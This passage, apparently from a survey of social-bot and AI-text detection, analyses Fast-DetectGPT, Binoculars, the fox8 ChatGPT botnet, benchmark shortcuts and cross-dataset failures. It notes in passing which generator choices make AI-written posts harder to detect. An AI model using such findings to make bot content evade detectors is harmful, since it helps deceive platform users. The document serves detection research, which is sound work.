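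Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, make a similar comparison by subtraction:

*d* = Σᵢ (log *q*(*x*ᵢ) − μᵢ) / √(Σᵢ σᵢ²)

At each point in the text, μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of log *q* over the words a model might have chosen there. *Glimpse* (2024) gives an example where the word after "President" is "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11. Suppose the same model supplies the candidate words and scores them, and the remaining 0.28 is spread evenly over 28 other words. The mean log-probability is then −2.24 and the standard deviation is 1.52. "Joe" scores 0.82, "Donald" scores 0.02, and each of the 28 rarer words scores −1.56. A text made up mostly of likely words such as "Joe" therefore gets a high total.

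Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both did well on long texts. Binoculars caught over 90% of the news articles, stories and student essays that ChatGPT wrote, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUC of 0.93 on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers still use both as standard baselines. *SPADE* (2026) runs them with the Falcon models that Binoculars originally used and with newer Llama and Qwen models.

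### Why short posts are hard

In the Fast-DetectGPT formula, the numerator grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the denominator grows with the square root of that number. A longer text therefore scores further from zero even if its word choices are no more typical of a model. Bao and colleagues report scores of around 3 for AI-written passages and close to 0 for human ones. An AI-written passage a tenth as long, with word choices just as typical of a model, would score 3/√10, or about 0.95. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this reduction in length lowers the AUC from 0.98 to 0.75.

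Posts are hard to classify for reasons besides their length. The first few words of any text are hard to predict because little context precedes them, and in a post they may be half of the text. Names, hashtags and abbreviations are hard to predict whether a person or a model wrote them. People also post quotations, and a model assigns high probability to famous text that appeared many times in its training data. When Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on 11 famous texts, it classified three as AI-written, including the US Constitution.

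*CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested both methods on posts about disasters. It started with 3,000 human posts and added three versions of each: one lightly proofread by a language model, one written by a model from a list of the facts in the original, and a copy of that AI-written version with some emotion added. The original and proofread posts counted as human, and the other two versions counted as AI. Average lengths ranged from 13 to 17 words.

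Across five pairs of language models, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUCs between 0.417 and 0.517, no better than guessing. Zhou and Zhan also set cut-offs using posts about a separate group of disasters, aiming to flag at most 5% of human posts. At those cut-offs, neither method caught more than 3.3% of AI-written posts.

Apart from the length of the posts, this test was hard because the generator had been fine-tuned to write disaster posts, and there are few ways to report an earthquake's magnitude and death toll. In 7% of cases the AI-written post was identical to the proofread human one, so no detector that reads only the text could have told them apart.

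### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer's search covered October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. While checking their sample, they noticed that some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites. The sites looked like news outlets, but they had hidden owners, shared an IP address and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer collected the 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and named the botnet fox8, after one of the sites.

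The operator had apparently posted ChatGPT's output to Twitter without filtering it. The bots' recent tweets included 1,205 that exposed the accounts as bots. About 81% of these were refusals to write something harmful, and 12% were replies to requests that ChatGPT couldn't carry out, such as reading a particular tweet. Harmful requests are the most likely to produce a refusal, so the 81% figure doesn't show that most of the operator's requests were for harmful content. Much of the bots' activity promoted cryptocurrency.

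Individually, the accounts looked fairly ordinary. On average, they had 74 followers and followed 140 accounts, and most were over seven years old. Many posted selfies, which the operator had taken from other people's pages. They posted a mix of original tweets (26%), replies (36%) and retweets or quotes (38%). The clearest sign of automation was that each bot followed about 13 others in the botnet.

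Botometer, formerly called BotOrNot, scores accounts from 0 to 5. With a cut-off of 2.5, it caught almost none of the bots. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, on bots that behaved differently.

Yang and Menczer then tried two AI-text detectors, GPTZero and a classifier that OpenAI has since withdrawn. OpenAI's web page required at least 1,000 characters, so they joined each bot's tweets into one text. Most of these texts scored near zero, perhaps because each combined unrelated outputs. When they scored each tweet separately, OpenAI's classifier gave very high scores to the tweets containing ChatGPT's refusals, but its scores for the rest were spread over the whole range. GPTZero gave probabilities near zero even to the refusals.

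Averaging the OpenAI classifier's scores over each account's tweets worked better. On a scale of 0 to 100, the bots averaged 57.7 and a comparison group of human accounts averaged 48.6. A cut-off of 52.7 gave the highest F1, 0.84.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, partly because Yang and Menczer chose the cut-off on the same accounts they scored. The human averages also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.7 against 2.6 for the bots. If both groups were roughly normally distributed, the cut-off caught about 97% of the bots and wrongly flagged about 34% of the humans. With equal numbers of each, those rates give an F1 of 0.84.

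The same problem appeared when Yang and Menczer applied the method to 1,986 random accounts active in May 2023. The method flagged 815 of them, or 41%. They examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave scores above 60 to "thank you" and "amen".

### What Fox8-23 compares

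The public dataset Fox8-23 combines the 1,140 bots with a comparison group of 1,140 human accounts. The human accounts came from four older datasets (botometer-feedback, gilani-17, midterm-2018 and varol-icwsm), with 285 chosen at random from each. Yang and Menczer chose these datasets because researchers had collected their tweets years before ChatGPT's release, which makes AI-written text among the human accounts very unlikely.

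However, the two groups differ in much more than who wrote the posts. The bots' tweets were collected in 2023, several years after the humans'. Some of the human tweets may predate November 2017, when Twitter doubled its character limit. All the bots belonged to one botnet that focused particularly on cryptocurrency, whereas the humans came from four unrelated collections.

A detector trained on part of Fox8-23 and tested on the rest could use any of these differences as a shortcut. The simplest is the phrase that exposed the botnet, which every bot had posted at some point and which people tweeting years before ChatGPT had no reason to use. A keyword search would therefore catch many of the bots without flagging any humans, but it would fail against any operator who deleted the phrase before posting. High scores on Fox8-23 may partly reflect such shortcuts, including those Wang and colleagues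 reported for TRACE-Bot. *POLAR* (2026), a method for measuring differences in writing style, uses the dataset for a more limited purpose, to check that it can detect coarse differences such as "as an AI" versus "lol".

Even very small differences of this kind can matter. When Zhou and Zhan cleaned their disaster posts, they removed usernames from some AI-written ones but accidentally left the retweet marker "RT" behind. The marker appeared on its own in 10.8% of the AI-written posts and in almost none of the human ones. A classifier that used only seven surface features, including this marker and post length, separated the original human posts from the factual AI-written ones with an AUC of 0.784. A detector trained on disaster posts had scored 0.733 on the same comparison. Its score fell to 0.594 after Zhou and Zhan removed the retweet markers, hashtags, links and similar features and retrained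 it.

A detector trained on other data can't learn Fox8-23's shortcuts, but it could still do better on that dataset if it happened to give higher scores to newer posts or to posts about cryptocurrency. Yang and Menczer's random accounts partly test whether newer posts get higher scores. Among those with at least four usable tweets, average scores did not differ significantly from those of the older human accounts, so the OpenAI classifier probably wasn't relying on the date. A stricter check would use people who were tweeting about cryptocurrency in early 2023.

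### Training on imitations of real users

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem in their training data by pairing each AI-written message with a human one from the same conversation. They collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 people from Reddit and Telegram, in 17 languages. For each message, they gave a language model a description of the person, based on their earlier posts, and had it write what that person might have said at the same point in the discussion. In half of the conditions, they also gave it some of the person's past conversations. The imitations were supposed to be about as long as the originals, and the researchers removed giveaways such as long dashes unless the person used them.

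They fine-tuned several models on these pairs, including two multilingual encoders, mBERT and a version of RoBERTa. The training and test sets had no people in common. They also tested the classifiers on Fox8-23, first on single posts and then on accounts, scoring each account by the average of its posts' scores. The table gives the AUCs.

| Detector | Posts, own data | Posts, Fox8-23 | Accounts, Fox8-23 |
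|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| Classifier using handcrafted language features | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| Fine-tuned mBERT | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |

The RoBERTa classifier's AUC on single posts fell from 0.969 to 0.714 when the classifier was tested on Fox8-23. The platform, the subjects and the model that generated the posts all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change caused the drop.

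Wrong labels may also explain some of the fall. Fox8-23 labels accounts rather than individual posts, and Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT wrote everything the bots posted. If the classifier was as good on Fox8-23 as on its own data, and any posts ChatGPT didn't write scored like human ones, those posts would have to make up 54% of the bots' output to bring the AUC down to 0.714. Retweets and quotes were 38% of the bots' activity. If the test included them, wrong labels could explain much of the fall, but probably not all of it.

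Detectors trained on other collections did worse. A RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiSocial, a dataset in which language models mostly rephrased existing posts, scored 0.974 on that dataset and 0.582 on Fox8-23. Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that imitating users in context gives better training data than rephrasing. The results fit this conclusion, but the datasets also used different generators, which could account for some of the gap.

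Longer posts were easier to classify. On the imitation data, the RoBERTa classifier's AUC was 0.920 for posts of up to 50 characters, 0.976 for those between 50 and 150, and 0.990 for longer ones. Binoculars' AUC rose from 0.615 for the shortest posts to 0.780 for the longest, still far below the trained classifier's AUC for the shortest posts.

Detection also depended on which model generated the text. RoBERTa scored 0.978 on text from a Gemma model with 8 billion parameters and 0.961 on text from a Qwen model with 235 billion. Binoculars fell much further, from 0.727 to 0.607. Trokhymovych and colleagues attribute the drops to model size, which is plausible, but they tested only one model from each family and so could not separate size from other differences between Gemma and Qwen. Giving the generator a person's past conversations also made its posts harder to detect, lowering RoBERTa's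 score from 0.986 to 0.953.

Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors that do well on Fox8-23 may struggle badly with more advanced bots. The bots in Fox8-23 used a language model from early 2023, and researchers found them only because the bots had revealed themselves, so they were probably easier to detect than most. Trokhymovych and colleagues also say that nobody should use their classifiers to ban accounts automatically.

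### From posts to accounts

The same mBERT classifier had an AUC of 0.720 on single posts from Fox8-23 and 0.989 on accounts. Averaging the weak scores from many posts cancels out much of the random variation between posts and leaves the small difference between the groups.

Suppose that scores for human posts and bot posts are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that their means differ by *d*. The AUC for a single post is then

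AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to *d* = 0.82. Averaging *n* independent posts leaves *d* unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so the AUC for an account is Φ(√*n* × *d*/√2). With 20 posts that gives Φ(2.61), or about 0.995.

The actual figure for mBERT with 20 posts per account was about 0.97. The main reason for the difference is that posts by the same account are not independent. They share an author or a prompt, a set of subjects and a style, so if one post gets a misleading score, the others probably will too. If the correlation between any two of their scores is ρ, then *n* posts give only as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. A correlation of 0.05 is enough to explain the difference.

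| Posts averaged | AUC if independent | AUC if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.97 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.99 |

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of posts would be worth only 20 independent ones, and the AUC could never exceed 0.995.

The correlation also depends on the classifier. Trokhymovych and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model as a third classifier. It scored slightly better than mBERT on single posts (0.722) but worse on accounts (0.941 against 0.989). By the same arithmetic, an account's posts were equivalent to about 15 independent posts for mBERT and about 7 for Gemma. Gemma's mistakes seem to have been concentrated on particular accounts, which a test on single posts would not reveal.

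Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, argue more generally for using many posts, with a suspected Twitter bot as their example. They measure the difference between human and AI writing by the total variation distance δ, which is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If δ is 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above about 0.6 on a single post. But the number of independent posts needed to reach a given AUC grows in proportion to 1/δ², so enough posts make detection possible whenever δ is above zero. If better language models halve δ, a detector needs four times as many posts, and even more if the posts depend on one another.

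The theorem describes the best possible detector, which uses the exact probability of each text for a human and for the AI. Real detectors only have estimates, and averaging over many posts doesn't correct estimates that are consistently wrong about someone. If a person's ordinary style resembles a language model's, their posts will probably keep getting high scores, and averaging those scores will make the wrong verdict look more certain.

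Many accounts also have too little text to average. Of the 1,986 random accounts that Yang and Menczer scored, 717 had fewer than four usable tweets among their 100 most recent.

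## What high benchmark scores measure

Most of the scores in the last two sections come from testing a detector on accounts from the same dataset that supplied its training accounts. On several popular benchmarks such scores are above 95%, which suggests that detectors can tell bots from people. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Detectors do score above 95% on benchmarks.
2. The labels in the benchmarks are correct.
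3. A detector can score that high only by recognising signs of automation.
4. The same signs separate bots from people outside the benchmark.

Bot detectors reach high accuracy on some benchmarks. Hays and colleagues looked up the best published accuracy for ten Twitter datasets and found that it was 0.95 or higher on six of them and between 0.81 and 0.93 on the other four.

The labels are less reliable. In yang-2013, accounts are labelled as bots if they tweeted links from public blacklists, and the accounts labelled human came from the same crawl but had not tweeted such links. A detector with an accuracy of 0.99 on this dataset is very good at finding accounts that spread malicious links, but people may run some of those accounts. For TwiBot-22, 17 researchers labelled only 1,000 of the million accounts by hand. According to *TwiBot-22*, each label was the majority verdict of five researchers,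 and these labels then guided an automatic procedure that labelled the rest. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that some of the "human" messages in their newer dataset, particularly those from Telegram, may have come from automated accounts. Critics have also disputed the labels of many individual accounts.

### How few questions it takes

Hays and colleagues tested whether a detector must recognise automation to score highly. They trained decision trees, which classify an account by applying a series of yes/no tests, such as whether it has more than a certain number of followers. They limited each tree to at most four tests per account and to the kinds of evidence that the best published detector had used. Where a shorter tree did about as well as a longer one, they reported the shorter one.

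| Dataset | Best published accuracy | Decision tree accuracy | Most questions per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 3 |
| yang-2013 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 4 |
| caverlee-2011 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 2 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 |
| pan-2019 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 2 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 4 |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 3 |
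| feedback-2019 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 3 |

The tree fell far short only on rtbust-2019, where the timing data was missing.

Cresci-2017, one of the most widely used of these datasets, has 10,894 bots and 3,474 humans. Its bots include purchased fake followers, accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome and accounts that spammed job offers. A neural network that reads tweets can classify the dataset almost perfectly, but a rule that labels an account human if it has ever tweeted the word "earthquake", and a bot otherwise, also has an accuracy of 0.98.

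The rule works because of how the human accounts were collected. An earlier project on natural disasters had used an automated account to reply to users who tweeted "earthquake" and ask about their situation. Anyone who gave a sensible answer was probably a person, so the human labels are unusually reliable. But this method also filled the human class with people who had tweeted about earthquakes, which bots promoting a mayoral candidate had no reason to do. Most people outside the dataset have never tweeted the word, so the rule would classify them as bots.

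The decision tree for caverlee-2011 relies on the date an account was created. Lee and colleagues collected the dataset's spam accounts with honeypots they ran between December 2009 and August 2010. Spam accounts tend not to last long, so very few of those they caught were more than a month old when the project began. The creation date therefore predicts the labels in this dataset well, but it would be of little use for classifying an account created today.

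### The verified accounts in TwiBot-20

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) set out to build a more varied benchmark, *TwiBot-20*. They started with 40 well-known accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, including those of Amazon and the basketball player Stephen Curry, along with ordinary users active in the same areas. They then traced follower and following links three steps out from each account.

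Five paid annotators then judged each account. If four agreed, their verdict became the label. Otherwise the team sent the account a simple question by direct message and judged any reply. They examined the remaining cases themselves and discarded those they could not agree on. The team labeled every verified account as human, regardless of the annotators' verdict.

A rule that labels every unverified account a bot and every verified account human has an accuracy of 0.82 on TwiBot-20. It catches all the bots because no bot in the dataset can be verified. Its balanced accuracy of 0.80 implies that it correctly labels about 60% of the humans and mistakes the other 40% for bots because they are unverified.

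This makes other scores on TwiBot-20 less impressive. Verified humans make up about 28% of the test accounts. If a detector classifies all of them correctly, an overall accuracy of 0.87 means an accuracy of 0.82 on the unverified accounts, where calling everyone a bot would score 0.75. By the same arithmetic, the tuned ChatGPT ensemble's 0.899 becomes 0.86. These detectors do use signals other than the badge, but much of their lead over simpler methods is on verified accounts, which the badge alone identifies as human. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* notes that the badge's value as evidence also changes with platform policy.

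Two other decisions probably raised scores on TwiBot-20. The team discarded disputed accounts, which removed some of the hardest cases. It also split the labelled accounts into training and test sets at random, so the test accounts came from the same follower networks and the same three months as the training accounts.

### The reply from the makers of cresci-2017

The researchers who built cresci-2017 objected to this analysis. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2023) argue that the "earthquake" tree relies on knowledge of how the dataset's accounts were collected, which nobody would have when checking an unknown account. They call this information leakage, and they also consider it unfair to compare a tree fitted to the quirks of one dataset with a detector meant for general use.

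The charge of leakage seems mistaken. Hays and colleagues let the decision tree choose from all the words in the tweets, and they report that only after training it did they discover why "earthquake" worked. Any language model trained on the same tweets could learn to use the same word.

Cresci and colleagues are right that a simple rule's success does not show that more complex detectors use the rule. A neural network that scores 1.00 on cresci-2017 may have found real signs of automation, and one given only an account's latest tweets may never receive the one about an earthquake. But a high score does not establish that a detector recognises automation, because a detector that recognised automation and one that recognised earthquake tweets would both score about 0.98.

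Cresci and colleagues also doubt that anyone could build a dataset without such quirks. Bots usually come in botnets, and accounts that one operator created for one purpose will resemble each other however carefully researchers sample them. Researchers also can't draw a random sample of all bots, because they don't know how many botnets exist or what the hidden ones look like. This is a good defence of the people who made the datasets, but it doesn't make the scores more informative, because a trait that one botnet's accounts share may be absent from the next botnet.

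The two groups agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Cresci and colleagues say that bot detection is far from solved, and part of their complaint is that earlier studies had already shown how poorly detectors generalise. They also point out that Hays and colleagues tested only detectors that learn from labelled accounts. Methods that search for groups of suspiciously similar accounts need no labels, so they can't learn a dataset's labelling quirks in the same way.

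### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A benchmark score measures how well a detector performs on one set of bots from one period. Cresci noted in 2020 that performance on other types of bots and at later times was unknown. But if detectors learned general signs of automation, a detector trained on one dataset should do reasonably well on the others.

Hays and colleagues tested this with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained one on each dataset and tested it on each of the others, using only the four account counts described in the first section. The forests did no better than guessing on most pairs of datasets, and the exceptions were mainly pairs that shared accounts or came from the same research group.

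Hays and colleagues then tested on each dataset after training on all the others. Balanced accuracy was 0.52 on gilani-2017, 0.53 on rtbust-2019, 0.55 on TwiBot-20 and below 0.60 on three others. It reached 0.62 on yang-2013, 0.77 on midterm-2018, 0.83 on cresci-2015 and 0.84 on cresci-2017. The two highest scores are misleading because both datasets contain the same 3,351 fake followers. In the test on cresci-2017, nearly a third of that dataset's bots were also in the training data.

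These falls started from below 95%. Using only four counts, the random forests had a balanced accuracy of between 0.71 and 0.83 on new accounts from the datasets they had trained on. For TwiBot-20, balanced accuracy therefore fell from 0.78 on familiar datasets to 0.55 on the unfamiliar one, which is still most of the way to chance (0.5).

Four counts may be too little information to recognise a new kind of bot, though detectors with more features had already failed in much the same way. In *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) trained random forests on 20 features, including how fast an account gained followers and how random its username looked. The random forests had a perfect AUC when trained and tested on a single dataset, but no dataset produced a detector that worked well on all the others, and some AUCs were below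 0.5.

Yang and colleagues suggest that some datasets may have contradictory labels because different people labelled them by different standards. They also found no clear relation between how easily outside detectors could classify a dataset and how well a detector trained on it worked elsewhere (rank correlation 0.18). An easy benchmark is therefore not necessarily good training data.

Another experiment by Hays and colleagues helps explain these failures. They trained decision trees to predict which dataset an account came from. For seven collections of spam bots, the balanced accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.14 for random guessing. The bots differed in simple ways. For instance, one group tweeted mostly in Italian, and most of the accounts in another had liked several tweets, while other spammers had not. For six collections of humans, the balanced accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.17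 for random guessing. This result is more surprising because all six collections are supposed to be samples of ordinary Twitter users. A detector that learns what humans look like from one of these collections also learns how the people who built it found them.

Disagreement between detectors is another reason to doubt that high scores hold beyond the benchmarks. Two detectors that are each right about 95% of the same accounts can disagree on at most 10% of them, but Hays and colleagues cite a comparison of three public detection tools that found significant disagreement.

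### From account counts to text

None of these transfer tests used the text that accounts had written, so they do not directly show that language models would fail too. Hays and colleagues find it implausible that a more powerful classifier would do much better, because simple rules already capture most of the signal in these datasets. This argument is reasonable for a neural network given the same four counts, but weaker for a model that reads posts, which might contain signs of automation that follower counts do not.

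In *Bot Meets Shortcut*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of how well a detector works on datasets it wasn't trained on. They trained a classifier on tweets encoded with RoBERTa. When the training and test accounts came from the same dataset, it scored 0.98 on cresci-2015, 0.93 on cresci-2017 and 0.70 on TwiBot-20. When it was trained on one cresci dataset and tested on the other, it scored 0.63, even though the two share thousands of bots. Between TwiBot-20 and the cresci datasets, it scored 0.41 and 0.46, no better than guessing.

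Profile descriptions transferred somewhat better between some datasets, with a score of 0.80 for cresci-2017 and midterm-2018. But every pairing with TwiBot-20 scored between 0.50 and 0.52.

So at least one language model failed to transfer in much the same way as the random forests. Language may explain part of the failure, since some accounts in cresci-2015 tweet in Italian. Qiao and colleagues list other differences between datasets that can make a detector fail, such as topics, collection methods and available account details. The test covered only one fairly old encoder. Larger fine-tuned models may transfer better, but their scores on a single benchmark are no evidence that they do.

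### Tying sentiment to the label

The main experiment in *Bot Meets Shortcut* tested how text-based detectors behave when their training data contains a shortcut. Zheng and colleagues chose four properties of text that should not by themselves reveal whether an account is a bot: sentiment, topic, emotion and expressed values. They used existing language models to label each account's tweets for these properties, then selected accounts so that one property matched the bot label perfectly.

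For sentiment, all the bots in the training set were positive and all the humans were negative. For topic, the bots tweeted about daily life and the humans about pop culture or sport. Zheng and colleagues then tested the detector on one set where the property had no relation to the label and another where they reversed the relation, for example by making the bots negative and the humans positive. Every set was half bots and half humans, so guessing would score 0.5.

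The table shows the accuracy of the RoBERTa detector in the sentiment experiment. The last two rows concern a remedy described below.

| Training data | Test data | cresci-2015 | cresci-2017 | TwiBot-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment unrelated to label | Unrelated | 0.955 | 0.900 | 0.685 |
| Sentiment tied to label | Unrelated | 0.780 | 0.625 | 0.523 |
| Sentiment tied to label | Reversed | 0.565 | 0.287 | 0.051 |
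| Tied, with encoder retrained on rewritten tweets | Unrelated | 0.907 | 0.836 | 0.580 |
| Tied, with encoder retrained on rewritten tweets | Reversed | 0.864 | 0.690 | 0.415 |

An accuracy of 0.051 means that the detector misclassified about 95% of the accounts. It had effectively become a sentiment classifier, since it labeled nearly every account with positive sentiment a bot. In what appears to be the same experiment, its confidence exceeded 90% for 946 of 1,002 accounts, so high confidence does not show that a detector has avoided shortcuts.

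The detector kept more of its accuracy on the cresci datasets, perhaps because it had other strong clues there. These datasets have many quirks, so those clues may not have been signs of automation.

Zheng and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 32% across the two tests, relative to the same detectors trained without a shortcut. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by about 50% when the relation between tone and automation was reversed and 17% when it was absent. BotRGCN, which also uses follower links, did only slightly better, with falls of 45% and 15%. The smaller falls are more relevant to ordinary use, where a chance relation is more likely to disappear than to reverse.

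Even the smaller falls come from a very artificial training set. No real dataset consists entirely of bots that post positive tweets and humans that post negative ones. Zheng and colleagues left out accounts with no clear leaning, and for the others they picked tweets that displayed the property. They found little difference between the topics of bots and humans in the original cresci-2017. The experiment therefore shows that text-based detectors will use a strong shortcut if the training data contains one, but not that existing detectors rely on sentiment or topic, or that they lose 32% of their accuracy in use.

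Strong shortcuts do exist, however. In cresci-2017, the word "earthquake" separates bots from humans almost as cleanly as sentiment did in these training sets, though nobody added it deliberately. Together, the two studies provide evidence that real benchmarks contain near-perfect shortcuts and that detectors that read text readily learn shortcuts of that strength.

Prompted models are much less exposed to this problem because they do not train on the benchmark. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on misinformation detectors. They had a language model rewrite texts to be positive or negative, and tied the tone to the label. The average accuracy of a BERT-based detector fell from 0.781 to 0.091 across 16 datasets. A prompted Mistral model's accuracy fell only from 0.539 to 0.519, but this stability has little value because the model was only slightly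 better than chance to begin with, much like the prompted bot detectors described earlier.

### Rewriting posts to remove a shortcut

Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to add altered copies of the training posts in which the suspected shortcut is reversed, a method called counterfactual augmentation. They asked a DeepSeek model to change a tweet's sentiment, or another property, while altering as few words as possible. For example, "Having a hard time" with a programming topic became "Having a great time". The rewrites kept about 70% of the original wording on average.

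They used the rewritten tweets in three ways. One was to balance each account separately. The detector read five tweets per account, so there were 32 ways to combine originals and rewrites, and the researchers chose the combination with the lowest bias score:

*f* = |(e^*R*pos − e^*R*neg) / e^*R*neu|

Here *R*pos, *R*neg and *R*neu are the shares of positive, negative and neutral tweets. An account with five positive tweets scores 1.72. Replacing two of them with negative rewrites lowers the score to 0.33.

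Another way was to balance the whole dataset. Half of the bots and half of the humans kept their original tweets, and the rest got rewritten ones. If all the bots started out positive and all the humans negative, about half of each group now had the opposite sentiment, so sentiment no longer predicted the label.

Finally, Zheng and colleagues retrained the encoder itself. They used more than 200,000 pairs of original and rewritten tweets to train RoBERTa to give both versions of a tweet similar vectors. If "hard time" and "great time" have nearly the same vector, the classifier has little information about sentiment to rely on by mistake.

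Retraining the encoder generally worked best on the harder datasets, as the last two rows of the table show. When sentiment was unrelated to the label in the test, retraining recovered about 77% of the lost accuracy on cresci-2017 but only 35% on TwiBot-20. Zheng and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 56% across their methods, but relative improvements look large when the starting accuracy is close to zero. In the reversed test on TwiBot-20, accuracy rose from 0.051 to 0.415, a 715% improvement, but the detector was still wrong more often than right.

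A more basic limitation of the method is that someone has to know what the shortcut is. Zheng and colleagues could ask for a change of sentiment because they had created the sentiment shortcut themselves. Before Hays and colleagues trained their decision tree, a researcher working on cresci-2017 would have had little reason to ask for tweets with mentions of earthquakes removed.

The rewriting prompt also gave DeepSeek the account's label, bot or human, and instructed it to preserve any features that made the account a bot. Only training tweets were rewritten, so this did not reveal the test labels, but the detector could have learned how DeepSeek portrays bots. After rewriting, many of the human training tweets contained AI-written words, so the method may be a poor fit for a detector meant to catch LLM-driven bots by their writing.

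### Choosing the training data

Yang and colleagues tried to improve transfer by choosing which datasets to train on. More training data should always help if the labels are correct and all the accounts come from the same population. Their cross-dataset tests had shown that neither condition was guaranteed, so they suspected that leaving out some datasets might work better.

Yang and colleagues took eight datasets and trained a random forest on each of the 247 combinations that included both bots and humans. These detectors used 20 features from an account's profile and none from its tweets. The researchers measured each detector's AUC on held-out accounts from its own training data and on four other datasets, and checked how closely its scores for 100,000 random accounts agreed with Botometer's. They ranked the detectors on each of these six tests, multiplied each detector's ranks together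 and picked the detector with the lowest product. This method favours detectors that do fairly well on every test over those that excel at one and fail another.

The winning detector was trained on five of the eight datasets. The training data left out a collection of bots that shared scam sites, a set of purchased fake followers, and caverlee-2011. The table compares the winning detector's AUC with the AUCs of a detector trained on all eight datasets and of Botometer, which used the same eight but more than a thousand features.

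| Test data | Botometer | All eight datasets | Selected five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared bots and verified humans | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Held-out accounts from the training datasets | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Selection clearly helped on midterm-2018, where discarding three datasets raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.99. The result for declared bots and verified humans is also better than it might seem after TwiBot-20, because Yang and colleagues marked the verified humans as unverified so that the detector could not use the badge to identify them.

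Selecting the training data made little difference on gilani-2017 and rtbust-2019, two hand-labelled datasets with more varied behaviour. Random forests trained on those datasets reached 0.84 and 0.87, so the 20 features did contain useful information about the accounts, but the detector did not learn to use it from the selected training data.

These results are also somewhat optimistic, because Yang and colleagues used the scores on all four outside datasets to pick the winner from 247 candidate detectors. They call these datasets unseen, and no detector trained on them, but picking the winner this way favours detectors that did well on them partly by luck. A fifth dataset that played no part in the choice would have given a fairer estimate.

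The cut-off did not transfer well either. On accounts from the training datasets, the selected detector reached its best F1, 0.94, at a cut-off of 0.48. On the outside datasets, the best cut-off was 0.32, and it gave an F1 of only 0.77. Yang and colleagues advise users to choose or create labelled datasets that suit their own topic and use those to select the training data. The advice is sensible, but it means that anyone who wants to use a detector on a new population must first label some of its accounts.

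## Kinds of bot missing from the training data

A detector trained on one kind of bot may miss another kind entirely, even if both were active on the same platform on the same day. Unlike concept drift, this failure can occur without any time passing, and the training data is still valid but lacks examples of the other kind.

The cross-dataset tests in the previous section combine the effect of missing bot types with the effects of other problems, such as different labelling standards and different ways of finding human accounts. The experiments below come closer to isolating the effect of missing bot types.

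### The social spambots of 2017

The best-known case comes from *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017), which studied what it called social spambots, accounts that promote something while otherwise passing for ordinary users. The first group, of nearly 1,000 accounts, worked for a candidate for mayor of Rome. Each had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of followers, and posted a few quotations, songs or videos a day. They all retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes. A second group promoted a phone app called Talnts, and a third advertised products on Amazon.

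Cresci and colleagues first checked which accounts Twitter had suspended after several years. Twitter had suspended 99% of a group that posted scam links and 73% of a set of purchased fake followers, but less than 5% of each group of social spambots. Account age does not explain the difference, since the scam-link accounts were younger than most of the social spambots. Twitter's rules might explain some of it, because the company could notice accounts that retweet a politician and choose not to suspend them.

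In the next test, human judges recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones, the figures given in the first section. Three of 247 paid workers judged each account, and the majority decided. They wrongly flagged 8% of genuine users. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the workers, because they had to pass a test that included older spam bots to take part, so the researchers had selected people who were good at spotting that kind.

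The results for BotOrNot (now Botometer) are the clearest evidence that the type of bot matters. It caught 95% of the Amazon advertisers but only 21% of the Rome retweeters. Both groups were on Twitter, and their accounts were created on average in 2011 and 2012, so age can't explain so large a gap. BotOrNot was trained on about 15,000 spam accounts, which the Amazon advertisers probably resembled more than the Rome retweeters did. A second detector, trained on older spammers, caught 41% of the Amazon group and 17% of the Rome group.

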